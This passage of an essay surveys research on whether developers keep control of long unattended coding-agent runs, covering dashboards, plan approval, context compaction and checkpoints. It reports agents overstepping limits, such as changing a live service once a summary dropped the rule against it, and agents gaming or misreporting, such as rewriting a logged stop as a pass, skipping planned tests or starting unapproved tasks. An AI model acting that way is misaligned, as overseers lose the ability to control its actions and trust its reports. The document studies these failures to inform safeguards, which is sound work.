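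The other explanation is that keeping track of the agents had been useful. Without ParallelPilot, participants had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, and two said this reinforced their memory. With the dashboard they did it less, and one described the change as "giving up my internal representation". Another compared it to an engineer becoming a manager, who pays more attention to goals but has less detailed knowledge to draw on when something goes wrong. One of the two participants who did not prefer ParallelPilot was "scared of giving up control".

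These accounts are plausible, but they come from people explaining their experience afterwards, and the experiment tested neither. A simpler possibility is that ParallelPilot gave participants almost no new way to affect an agent, since they could already open its window and type an instruction. Of the four abilities that make up actual control, the dashboard mainly improved seeing, and only at a distance. On this view, participants' ratings of control stayed about the same because their actual control changed little.

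With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of dashboards to felt control. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true average change between a fall of 0.6 points and a rise of 1.3. Even a rise of 1.3 would be only half the increase of about 2.6 points in participants' awareness of overall progress. The result is fairly good evidence that, in this setting, people can become much more aware of their agents without feeling correspondingly more in control of them.

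The gain in throughput is harder to interpret. ParallelPilot combined an AI planner, a logger and a dashboard, and the study can't separate their effects. Participants did not have to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that completed tasks matched real changes, but did not measure how well participants understood those changes or how many mistakes they missed. If the additional tasks needed more review or repair later, that work would offset some of the time saved.

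The participants also stayed at their desks throughout and worked on small apps that they would never have to maintain. Their sessions were short enough that they could probably remember most of what they had asked for. A developer who returns to a migration after 15 hours would have forgotten more, so a saved summary might help them more. A card that started blinking at 21:00, while they were away, would not help unless it also messaged their phone.

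## Why a successful run can feel out of control

There are few first-hand accounts of losing control of a run that took hours and succeeded. No study seems to have measured whether developers feel less in control as runs get longer, for instance by asking the same developers how in control they felt after six minutes and after six hours.

The closest account of this feeling is *The Coming Loop*, a 2026 essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher. It is about setups in which the agent reports that it has finished and the harness decides whether to send it back to work. Ronacher is used to steering an agent as it works and reviewing the result. In these longer loops, he writes, "My role is reduced to that of a messenger." He also wants to be able to explain the code he ships without first asking an agent to explain it.

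However, Ronacher also dislikes much of the code such loops produce, which he finds repetitive and too defensive, so he isn't describing a clear success. He mentions agents working uninterrupted for thirty minutes or more, not six hours. He is happy with the same method for some jobs, such as moving a library from one programming language to another or running experiments whose code he'll throw away. He is uneasy about using it for code he wants to keep and understand, and the length of the run seems to matter less.

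Two students describe something similar in *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), a study of a university course. In the course, 18 pairs of students each had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. One student had little time to review the agent's code and felt that "the project was slipping out of my control". The other lost control when they needed "to increase the volume of code", and their team added 57,000 lines of content that its game never used. Neither project was a clear success. The students worked in many sessions, with a median of eight hours in total.

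Most other reports of lost control involve failures. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 public incidents with coding agents, and in 16 of them people noticed the problem only after it had done damage. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025), some of the 16 participants gave lack of control as a reason not to adopt such tools. But they were using early models, and they rated the resulting code 2.8 out of 5 on average.

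Some reports of long runs are positive. *I Built an AI Orchestrator and Ran It Overnight* (2026) reports that agents left to work for ten hours completed 15 tasks "surprisingly well". *TheBotCompany* (2026) describes 142 hours of agent work on four projects without human intervention after the initial setup, but it evaluates the software rather than anyone's experience of waiting for it. Nobody knows how common the feeling of lost control is, and any explanation of it has to rely mostly on studies of shorter tasks.

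### An argument from unseen choices

One explanation has four premises:

1. People feel in control when they see their own choices shape what happens.
2. During an unattended run, the agent makes many choices that the developer neither made nor saw.
3. Passing tests do not reveal those choices.
4. The developer still has to answer for the code and change it later.

If all of these are true, a developer can receive good code and still have reason to feel that they have lost control of the project. The choices they didn't see would matter much less if they never had to deal with the code again.

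### Whose choices shaped the code

In the aeroplane experiment, people felt less like the cause of a manoeuvre when a computer made more of the decisions. Pinto and colleagues' survey, which 33 of the 36 students answered, suggests something similar about software. The typical student claimed credit for 50% of the project's ideas but only 20% of its code. One student said, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer". About half of the students agreed that the code reflected their own ideas, but only 27% agreed that it was truly theirs.

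Pinto and colleagues could compare the two partners in 14 pairs. In ten of them, the partner who had made more commits, and so had probably directed the agent more, felt more ownership of the code. But those partners did not report knowing the code significantly better. People may therefore feel that code is theirs because they directed the agent, even if they don't understand the code.

This only weakly supports the idea that feeling in control depends on one's own choices. Ownership is a different feeling from control, and the gap between partners was barely statistically significant in a study that tested many relationships. Students also didn't report noticeably less ownership when agents had made more of their team's commits. They reported more ownership when they had read more of the code, but students who already cared about their project may have read more of it.

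The evidence that agents make many of the choices is much stronger. Half of the students' recorded prompts had 15 words or fewer, and 13% had at most three, such as "continue". The course required a written specification for each part of the application to keep the students in charge of the decisions. Agents committed 69% of these specifications too, in one case after a student typed "you can write the spec".

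Even detailed documentation leaves choices open. When Shafique and colleagues had agents rebuild Linux utilities, they found a manual that contradicted itself, tests that required undocumented behaviour, and programs that behaved differently from their manuals. Somebody had to decide which source was right. In the payment migration, the agent might find at 21:00 that the shop's tests and the new library's manual disagree about timed-out payments, when nobody is awake to ask.

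People can settle many of these questions in advance. In *notes from an autonomous build*, the team wrote nine planning documents, including 14 edge cases, before its agents started. It called letting an AI loose on an undecided design a different experiment, "and a scarier one".

### What passing tests leave open

Suppose one version of the migration treats a timed-out payment as failed and another treats it as pending. If both versions pass every test, the developer can't tell from the tests which one the agent wrote. Better tests rule out more versions, but they always leave some choices unchecked.

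*se and agentic workflow*, a programmer's blog post, gives an example from economic data analysis. An agent produced a clean report and a plausible table, but its program handled missing values in two places. Each choice was reasonable alone, but together they changed the number of cases in a calculation, which was easy to miss in the final output.

Weak tests hide even more, such as the options that the rebuilt version of *less* accepted but ignored. One student team generated 13,000 tests, none of which exercised its application.

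*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) argues that code can remain a "black box" if the tests are rigorous enough. The tests should check real outcomes, and the agent that wrote the code should not also write them. For the migration, a test could repeat a timed-out payment in the payment company's test system and confirm that the customer paid only once. This would settle whether the repeated payment causes a double charge without anyone reading the code, but only if somebody thought to test for it.

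People don't necessarily notice what a passing test doesn't check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks missed. One program was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

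Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They nearly always checked further, but often too generally to help, such as by running the supplied example again. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This result complicates the argument, because most participants felt fine about code containing decisions they had neither made nor noticed. Unseen choices can only bother a developer who suspects they exist. A diff of 140 files gives more reason for suspicion than one short function, and an experienced developer may know better what to worry about. That could explain why only some developers complain.

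### Answering for code someone else wrote

Dissanayake and colleagues describe a mismatch between authorship and responsibility, in which people must answer for code they didn't write or closely follow. One of their participants "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation" and accepted the code anyway. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

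Among Pinto and colleagues' 33 students, 52% felt responsible for defects in their code. But 55% said they could not modify the code without the agent, and 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague. Only six students (18%) both felt responsible for defects and said they couldn't change the code themselves.

These are students' opinions of their own knowledge. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding directly. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if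 a line changed. They then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

Students who used the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions. Their better start also gave them little advantage when they had to extend the game. Balepur and colleagues report that agent users did worse at extending it than chatbot users whose first version was equally accurate. That comparison is hard to interpret because a student whose agent produced a mediocre game may differ from one who wrote an equally mediocre game by hand. The drop in understanding is the clearer result, though the agent used GPT-4.1, an old model. Students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

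A developer who can't change the payment migration by hand in March may not need to, because an agent can do it. Ronacher worries about teams that lose the ability to change code by hand and then lose access to the models or can no longer afford them. In *why agents DO NOT write most of our code*, the software company Octomind lists "loss of mental model" as a problem even assuming an agent can deliver features with little help.

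None of these studies examined whether being responsible for unfamiliar code makes people feel out of control. But they show that someone can be responsible for working code without understanding it. Whether that bothers them probably depends on whether they expect to need that understanding.

### Compilers and contractors

Developers already rely on work they never inspect. A compiler turns their code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads, and few people complain of losing control to it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how this became normal. When programmers could no longer check every instruction an early compiler produced, other people developed ways to check the compiler itself, such as standard test suites and mathematical proofs of correctness.

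The comparison shows that hidden work alone doesn't cause the feeling. A compiler has very little influence on what the program does. If the code treats a timed-out payment as failed, the compiled program will too. A coding agent, however, has to guess at intentions the user left unstated and may even change its own tests, as Ferris and Bonilla point out. In the migration, the agent itself decides how to treat a timed-out payment.

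A contractor is a better comparison because contractors also interpret vague requests. But clients can usually ask a contractor why they did something, and a contract may make the contractor pay for mistakes. If a contractor delivered 140 changed files overnight and then disappeared, the developer might well feel the same unease.

### Whether the feeling fades

Developers may get used to unattended runs. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work with fewer approvals but also interrupt it more often, and neither habit shows how they feel. Ronacher isn't sure he will still want to understand his code in a few years.

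The feeling could fade even if it was justified. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. This may happen quickly. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it may not be reliable.

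A developer could also relax for a good reason. After fifty migrations, they might know which decisions an agent tends to get wrong and check those first. To tell this apart from complacency, researchers would have to follow developers for months and record both how they feel and how many mistakes they catch.

### When the run only seemed to succeed

The feeling might also be a correct warning that the code isn't as good as it looks. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a developer's work on a social app. After every change, the agent reports that it is done, and Meiklejohn clicks around until he finds what doesn't work. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) suspects that most people who say their agents worked reliably for hours believe this because they haven't looked closely enough.

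The best evidence for this objection is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write a program and then repeatedly extend it. Each of the 36 programs has three to eight stages, and the agent learns each stage's requirements only on reaching it. At every stage, the agent can see its earlier code but not its earlier conversation or the tests.

The best model, GPT-5.5, passed the tests of the main, explicitly stated functions at 67% of stages, but it passed every test at only 15%. A developer who tried out the main features would often have thought the program worked. The 15% figure is low partly because one early mistake can cause test failures at every later stage.

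Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. They give each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(number of lines)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten simple functions with three paths and nine lines each have a weight of 3 × √9 = 9, or 90 in total. A program with these 11 functions has an erosion of 200/290, or 69%.

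That is close to the agents' average of 68%. The average across 473 Python projects on GitHub was 34%. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the GitHub projects. The comparison is loose, since the agents were building small programs from scratch and many of the GitHub projects were well established. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code cut its average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the model then passed every test at only 9% of stages. With most models, such instructions made the code better at the start but didn't stop it from getting worse.

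Newer models do better but still seem to have the problem. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* reports a September 2026 trial in which Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed every test at 10 of 30 stages. Defects still accumulated, and the trial covered only six of the programs. Horthy's company, HumanLayer, had also let agents build software with little supervision for three or four months, and eventually abandoned the 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code they produced. HumanLayer sells tools for keeping developers involved, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

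In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 took about six minutes per stage, or roughly half an hour for a typical program. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the effects of changing requirements than about an agent working for six hours on one request. For the payment migration, it suggests that the code might pass every test tonight but be harder to extend in March, which would be a good reason for a developer to feel uneasy.

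But hidden defects can't explain every case. Checkly's overnight rewrite succeeded, so Gorman's claim that nobody has achieved reliable long runs is too strong. The feeling also seems to be a poor sign of defects. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Confidence in code isn't the same as felt control, but there is no evidence that felt control tracks defects any better.

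A developer can also be right to feel out of control when the code has no defects. A run can end well even though nobody could easily have stopped or repaired it along the way. For this reason, *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) scores how easily people could understand, interrupt, correct, reverse and take over an agent's work, separately from the defects in its process.

### An operator who never read the code

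One way to test whether unread code makes people lose control is to look at someone who can't read code, who would have no control if it did. Ferris and Bonilla describe a woman without formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have written it herself. The platform handles scheduling and payroll and helps with clinical notes, and the practice uses it for its daily work. The study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records.

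She kept control of a few important decisions:

- She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
- After tests and a review by a separate agent, she tried the change on a private copy of the platform.
- Nothing reached the real platform without her approval, and the agents had no access to real patient data.
- She decided which lessons from past failures the agents would carry into later sessions.

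She also said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and had the agents recreate a failure on purpose to see whether the test caught it.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but less well for things she couldn't. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without anyone being told. Another monitor wrongly classified slow but legitimate work as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

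The case is good evidence that a person can have substantial actual control without reading code. It doesn't refute the argument from unseen choices, because she made many of the choices that mattered to her and saw their effects. Ferris and Bonilla also did not measure whether she felt in control. If she did, it may have helped that she had never known the code of her own systems line by line. A developer who has known theirs that well for ten years could feel the loss of that knowledge.

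### Four versions of the payment migration

Changing one thing about the migration at a time helps to separate the possible causes. In the original version, the developer leaves at 18:00, can't reach the agent overnight, and returns at 09:00 to find good code but feels a loss of control. Nobody has tried the following comparisons, so they show only what each possible result would mean.

**With a decision log**, the code is the same, but the agent also lists the choices it made, such as "a timed-out payment counts as failed". If the developer now feels in control, the problem was that they couldn't see the choices. If they agree with everything on the list and still feel uneasy, it probably matters to them that they didn't make the choices themselves. A dashboard that only shows which agents are busy wouldn't test this, which may be one reason Long and colleagues found no clear increase in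 felt control with theirs.

**With an unused stop button**, the developer can end the run from their phone all evening but never does. Since the code is again the same, any relief must come from knowing that they could have stepped in. The noise experiments make this plausible for the evening. But at nine in the morning there is nothing left to stop, and the developer still has 140 unfamiliar files. If the button helps in the evening but not the next morning, that would suggest that "I've lost control" refers to two problems, one during the run and one after it.

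Imagine that a trusted colleague makes the same changes as the agent, and the developer sees none of the work. If the developer feels just as uneasy, the cause is delegation and has little to do with AI. If the developer feels better, the reason may be that the colleague can explain the changes, share the blame and fix what breaks. If the unease returns when the colleague resigns and can't be reached, it came from being left alone with the code, since the code hasn't changed.

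**Rerun with a different design.** The developer sends the same request again the next night. The second result also passes every test, but it treats timed-out payments as pending and organises the code differently, which shows the developer that their request didn't settle either question. If they felt in control after the first run but not after the second, they had believed that their instructions determined the design. This can happen even when both versions are good. The developer can now also compare the two designs and choose one. If choosing restores the feeling of control, they only needed a say in the result, without having to write the code or watch the agent write it.

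## Agreeing on a plan before the run

The developer can also make decisions before the run starts. If the agent reads the code and writes a plan while the developer is still at their desk at 17:30, they can find the question of how the shop should treat a timed-out payment in the plan and answer it before leaving. At 21:00, nobody would be available to decide. The disadvantage is that the developer has to decide before anyone has seen what breaks.

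### What a usable plan contains

Agents tend to fill gaps in their instructions without mentioning it. One developer described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't" to Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. They scored planning documents from 114 open-source projects against an international standard for software requirements, and drew 40 recommended practices from the best ones. Several of these matter for a run that nobody will watch:

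- **Scope.** The plan lists what the agent should leave alone as well as what it should change.
- **Design choices.** It gives limits that someone can measure. One project asked for results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices" where another might have written "fast".
- **Forbidden actions.** It uses binding words. One team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.
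- **Tests of completion.** It names a target and a command that checks it, such as one that fails if tests cover less than 80% of the code.
- **Assumptions and open questions.** It marks them, so that the developer can see what nobody has decided yet.

Bug fixes made up 11.8% of saved changes in the third of projects with the best documents, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the better-documented projects also had more contributors, with a median of 12.5 against 3, so the documents may not be the reason for the difference.

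### Specifications as the agent's input

Specification-driven development turns such a document into the agent's main instruction. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, define it as a team's commitment to start every substantial planned change from a written specification, which the team stores and reviews alongside the code. If the two don't match, the team openly corrects one of them.

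They distinguish system specifications, which apply to every change, from feature specifications, which describe one. In the payment migration, "never log a card number" is a system specification, and "a timed-out payment counts as pending" is a feature specification. An agent that has only the feature specification may write code that works but breaks the shop's general rules.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers do, using 21 interviews, Reddit discussions and 266 active software projects. The agent usually drafts the specification and the developer corrects it. Some developers found that this clarified what they wanted. One reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?"

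However, most of the interviewees who used such tools but had not built one read only parts of the specifications, or had other agents review them. Nearly all interviewees relied mainly on tests that agents had written. An agent can therefore write the specification, the code and the tests, while the developer reads only part of the specification.

Most interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, and some gave them longer tasks with less supervision. They couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. One team on Reddit concluded after months of using specifications, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

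### Waypoint

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) is the most direct test of plan approval. It began with interviews of ten practitioners about the plans agents already write. Six skimmed plans or limited their reading time, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Waypoint, the tool they built in response, displays the plan as a structured document inside a code editor. The plan opens with the expected result, what it excludes, and which code and documents the agent read or could not reach. Below that, it shows:

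1. Assumptions, each labelled by its support: code in the project, an outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing.
2. Design decisions, with the reason for each and the alternatives the agent rejected.
3. Completion criteria, divided into those a command can check and those only a person can judge.

Waypoint collapses details that only the agent needs. The developer can comment on any passage, edit it, reject an assumption or decision, and add or remove criteria. The agent then revises the plan, and Waypoint keeps each earlier version as a read-only copy. The agent starts work on the code only when the developer clicks "Accept plan".

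Sixteen people tried Waypoint and an agent's ordinary plan mode, in which they read the plan as text and asked for changes in the chat. Four were students, and only two had more than five years of professional experience. Half used Claude Code and half used Codex. They planned features for recovering deleted bookmarks and reordering lists by hand in an open-source bookmark manager they had never worked on. Each person stopped after accepting a plan for each feature, and the researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help.

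| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing and revising, including the agent's revisions | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Felt in control (1–5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Could judge the plan's assumptions (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Would let the agent carry out the plan alone (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Participants' requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, about tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
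| Participants' commitments that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average length of the run | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

The differences in review time and the three ratings were statistically significant. The commitments were requirements, design choices and checks that participants had asked for and the agent had put in the plan.

Waypoint did not clearly improve participants' understanding of the plans. Their scores on a three-question quiz didn't differ significantly, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. When asked to choose, though, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them the better understanding. Their workload scores on a standard questionnaire didn't differ significantly, even though reviewing took more than twice as long.

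People felt more in control with Waypoint, whereas the ParallelPilot dashboard made people more aware of their agents but not clearly more in control of them. That feeling had some basis in actual control, because people using Waypoint could change what the agent was going to do, and the agents mostly did what they asked. The smaller differences deserve some caution, though, because Felder and colleagues tested many questionnaire items separately and participants could probably tell which tool was the researchers' own. The greater willingness to let the agent work alone is also less reassuring without a measurable gain in understanding, although three questions about an unfamiliar program could easily miss a modest gain.

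The question about control concerned reviewing the plan. Nobody asked participants how they felt during the run or the next morning, and the runs lasted minutes.

All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, as did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. For tasks of this size, agents didn't need a plan to pass the tests, but having one helped with details the tests didn't cover.

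### Why plans fail during long runs

People can't write down requirements they haven't thought of. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that a network restriction made impossible, and the restriction was described only in another team's documentation. Another said some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". Agarwal and colleagues found that developers' intentions kept changing as they built.

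Suppose the developer and the agent agree to leave refunds on the old payment library. At 22:00 the agent discovers that the old library can't refund a payment made through the new one. The agent can either extend the migration to refunds or leave some customers unable to get their money back. The plan the developer approved doesn't cover this choice.

Agents also depart from decisions that the plan did settle. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. Nothing forced the agents to follow it, and some skipped steps or changed their order. The agents still fixed more bugs with the plan than without one, but a plan with a missing step could be worse than no plan.

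Repeating the plan every five actions improved the success rate of all four models. Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it, which would be a bigger problem in a six-hour run than in a single bug fix. Their models were much weaker than today's best. Newer ones may follow plans more closely, but they still deviate sometimes. In one Waypoint run, the agent ordered a list by a method that the accepted plan had ruled out.

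### Constraints lost in compaction

If the plan exists only in the conversation, compaction can also remove parts of it during the run.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied this in runs with time limits of six to ten hours. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the harness instructed the model to keep such constraints. Once a summary had dropped a rule, nothing restored it.

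Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. An ordinary six-hour run might lose fewer rules, because both models are older and the researchers made the harness compact the context earlier than usual.

They also examined 44 real sessions between developers and Claude Code. The first summary after an instruction left out 6% of requested features, but 37% of instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often work out from its files what it is building, but not that the developer told it to leave the refund code alone.

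Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing a rule led agents to break it, because the cheating they saw had begun before the first compaction. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Missing Boundary*. They gave five models simulated office and computer-administration tasks that the agent could finish properly or by a forbidden shortcut. Partway through, the harness replaced the history with a summary that either kept or omitted the rule against the shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in none of the 100 runs whose summary kept the rule and in 87 of the 100 runs whose summary omitted it.

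In one task, an agent had to prepare a rollback of a failing service but not carry it out. If a trial failed, it was to wait for the person in charge. The trial did fail. When the agent's summary included the constraint, it asked that person for permission. When the summary left the constraint out, the same model immediately changed the live service and reported that the change was "warranted".

The 87% figure is high partly because it comes from the four of ten tasks where agents had most often broken the constraint. Across all ten, the rate was 62%, and it fell to zero when agents could see the original instructions. The researchers deliberately left the constraint out of the summaries, and the tasks took only a few steps. The experiment therefore shows what agents may do after losing a constraint, but not how often they lose one during a six-hour run.

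An earlier part of the study, with six other tasks and 300 runs per combination, points to a second safeguard:

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the constraint | 0% | 9% |
| Summary omitted the constraint | 0% | 55% |

Agents sometimes broke the constraint even when they could see it, but never when the action was unavailable. For the payment migration, withholding the password to the live payment system is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

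Some constraints, such as "prefer the simpler design", have no such lock, but the harness can copy them unchanged into every summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that compaction raised violations from 0% to 30% across seven models, and that preserving the constraint this way brought them back to 0%, though Chen also reports cases in which the method fails. The preserved text took up about 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words. Keeping the plan in a file also helps if the agent rereads it.

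### Reading the plan as a record

A developer who spent 18 minutes on a plan may be tempted the next morning to treat it as an accurate description of the code. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated their plans this way. One practitioner in Felder and colleagues' study barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before".

With ordinary plan mode, that person would have been wrong about seven of the 18 commitments that Felder and colleagues traced. In six of the seven, the agent skipped planned tests, a final check or delivery in small steps. One agent had promised to compare its work with every requirement at the end, but the promise appeared in the run's log only where the agent had repeated the plan. Another run passed every feature test, although the agent had stopped after the server code and never made the planned changes to the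 website and mobile app.

Waypoint's agents followed 31 of 33 commitments, which makes the habit more defensible but still not safe. Several checks would justify relying on the plan further:

- The developer compares the code with the version they accepted. If the agent can edit the plan at 21:00, the plan and the code may agree the next morning on something nobody approved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly asks whether a changed action needs new approval, and warns that an approval step may record only that someone clicked.
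- Each commitment has its own number and a result linked to it, such as the output of a test. Missing results and departures from the plan appear as such.
- The harness or a separate program produces that result. In Waypoint, the agents themselves marked 161 criteria as complete and attached the evidence, while 49 that needed human judgement stayed open.
- A program lists every changed file that the plan didn't mention, since checking each promise would not reveal extra work.

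*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) distinguishes checks made while the agent works, when it says it has finished, and after the run. Only checks made while it works, such as gates between stages, can prevent a forbidden action. The later checks are enough for a missing test, which the developer can still add in the morning.

### A plan for the payment migration

The developer might approve the following plan before leaving at 18:00. Nobody has tested it, and a real one would be longer.

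| Plan | Doubt it settles | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope.** Move checkout and subscription payments to the new library. Leave refunds on the old one. | Whether the agent should change the refund code | Whether the shop can still refund payments made through the new library |
| **Design.** A timed-out payment counts as pending. Every retry MUST reuse the identifier of the first attempt. | What a timeout means, and who decided it | How long an order can stay pending before the shop cancels it |
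| **Forbidden.** The agent MUST NOT use the live payment system or edit existing tests. It has no live password, and the harness blocks changes to those tests. | Whether the agent can charge a real card overnight, even after compaction | Whether the new code will charge customers correctly once it goes live |
| **Assumption, not yet checked.** The new library accepts cards that customers have saved. Test this first and stop if it is false. | Whether the agent will build on this for six hours before testing it | Whether it holds for kinds of card missing from the test |
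| **Finished when** all tests pass, no calls to the old library remain outside the refund code, and a retried payment in the test system produces one charge. | Whether "finished" means more than the agent's word | What happens in cases that no test covers |
| **Anything else.** Choose the option that is easiest to reverse and add it to a list of decisions. | Whether the agent should wait all night for an answer | Whether it will notice that it is making a decision, and whether the developer will agree |

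The first row contains the refund problem, and a developer could easily approve that row without noticing it. If the agent notices the problem at 22:00, the last row at least means it goes on a list for the morning. If the agent doesn't notice, the code will match the plan, and the shop may first learn of the problem when a customer asks for a refund.

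## Checkpoints during the run

Under the plan, when the agent discovers the refund problem at 22:00, it chooses the most reversible option and adds it to a list. The developer could have told it to stop and ask instead. A checkpoint is a point where the run stops until a person has looked or decided, though some products use the word for a saved copy of the files. Checkpoints let the developer make some of the decisions that an unattended agent would make alone, but every stop takes time and requires somebody to be there.

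### What can trigger a stop

| Trigger | Example in the payment migration | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| End of a stage | The agent has finished checkout and is about to start on subscriptions. | The harness, if it knows the stages |
| Risky action | The agent is about to change the live database. | The harness, from the command or the file name |
| Ambiguity | The tests and the new library's manual disagree about timed-out payments. | The agent, or another model reading its work |
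| Departure from the plan | The agent edits the refund code, which the plan excluded. | The harness, for a forbidden file, but only a careful reader for a changed design |
| Time or money | The run has lasted two hours or used up its budget. | The harness |

The checkpoint triggers that software can detect most reliably are not always the most informative. A harness can measure twenty minutes exactly, but Hall (2026) points out in *Long-running coding agents* that an agent may rightly spend twenty minutes on a slow test. Another may spend the same time switching back and forth between two incompatible designs. An ambiguity is a much better reason to involve the developer, but the agent has to detect it first.

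### Enforced stops and requested stops

A harness can enforce a checkpoint by blocking further commands until a person responds. A developer can also tell the model to stop at certain points, which is easier to set up but depends on the model following the instruction.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined how well such instructions worked in nine pieces of their own work with Claude Code, including a numerical solver, a video-analysis program and two book revisions. A person had to approve the specification, the plan and the task list before the agent could carry them out. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. Nearly all of these controls were instructions to the model.

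In 247 of these comparisons, the agent reported undeclared changes 11 times and stopped because of them only four times. In three other cases it recorded a reason and continued. Once it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry remained, but the agent went on to the next block without hearing from anyone.

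People weakened the checkpoints too. After one false alarm, Abdo and Brom told the agent to resume without asking at each step. In another case, the agent asked whether to replace the figures in a chapter and treated a vague reply as consent. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent started them within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later had the change reversed.

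The researchers designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse the logs. The audit had no comparison without the controls, so it can't show how many mistakes they prevented. But it does show that a model can record a stop and then continue past it.

Enforcement alone would not have solved the problem. Six of the 11 reports, and three of the four actual stops, came from a cloud file-syncing program. A harness that applied the rule literally would have stopped all 11 times. In the payment migration, one false alarm at 18:40 could leave the agent idle until morning. Abdo and Brom suggest listing known outside programs in advance and comparing file contents instead of dates, though they haven't tested this.

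### Rules for ending a run

Some triggers should end the run instead of pausing it. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends giving an unattended agent a spending limit, a way to detect that it is making no progress, and a named set of outcomes:

- *success*, when the work has passed its check
- *no-op*, when there was nothing to do
- *blocked*, when the agent needs something it doesn't have
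- *stalled*, when repeated attempts have brought no progress
- *exhausted*, when the budget has run out

Outcomes need distinct names so that an agent that runs out of budget does not report success. For the migration, the developer might define "stalled" as three attempts in a row without fixing a failing test. Macedo examined 50 published instructions for agents that work in repeated rounds and found that 74% named their outcomes. Only 36% required human approval at some point, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions or changes to a live system.

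Limits also work better when the harness keeps count. Abdo and Brom cite a study of scientific software in which some agents had limits only in their prompts. One of these agents ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30.

### Where developers want agents to check in

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their other preferences partly matched the problems that had made them step in before:

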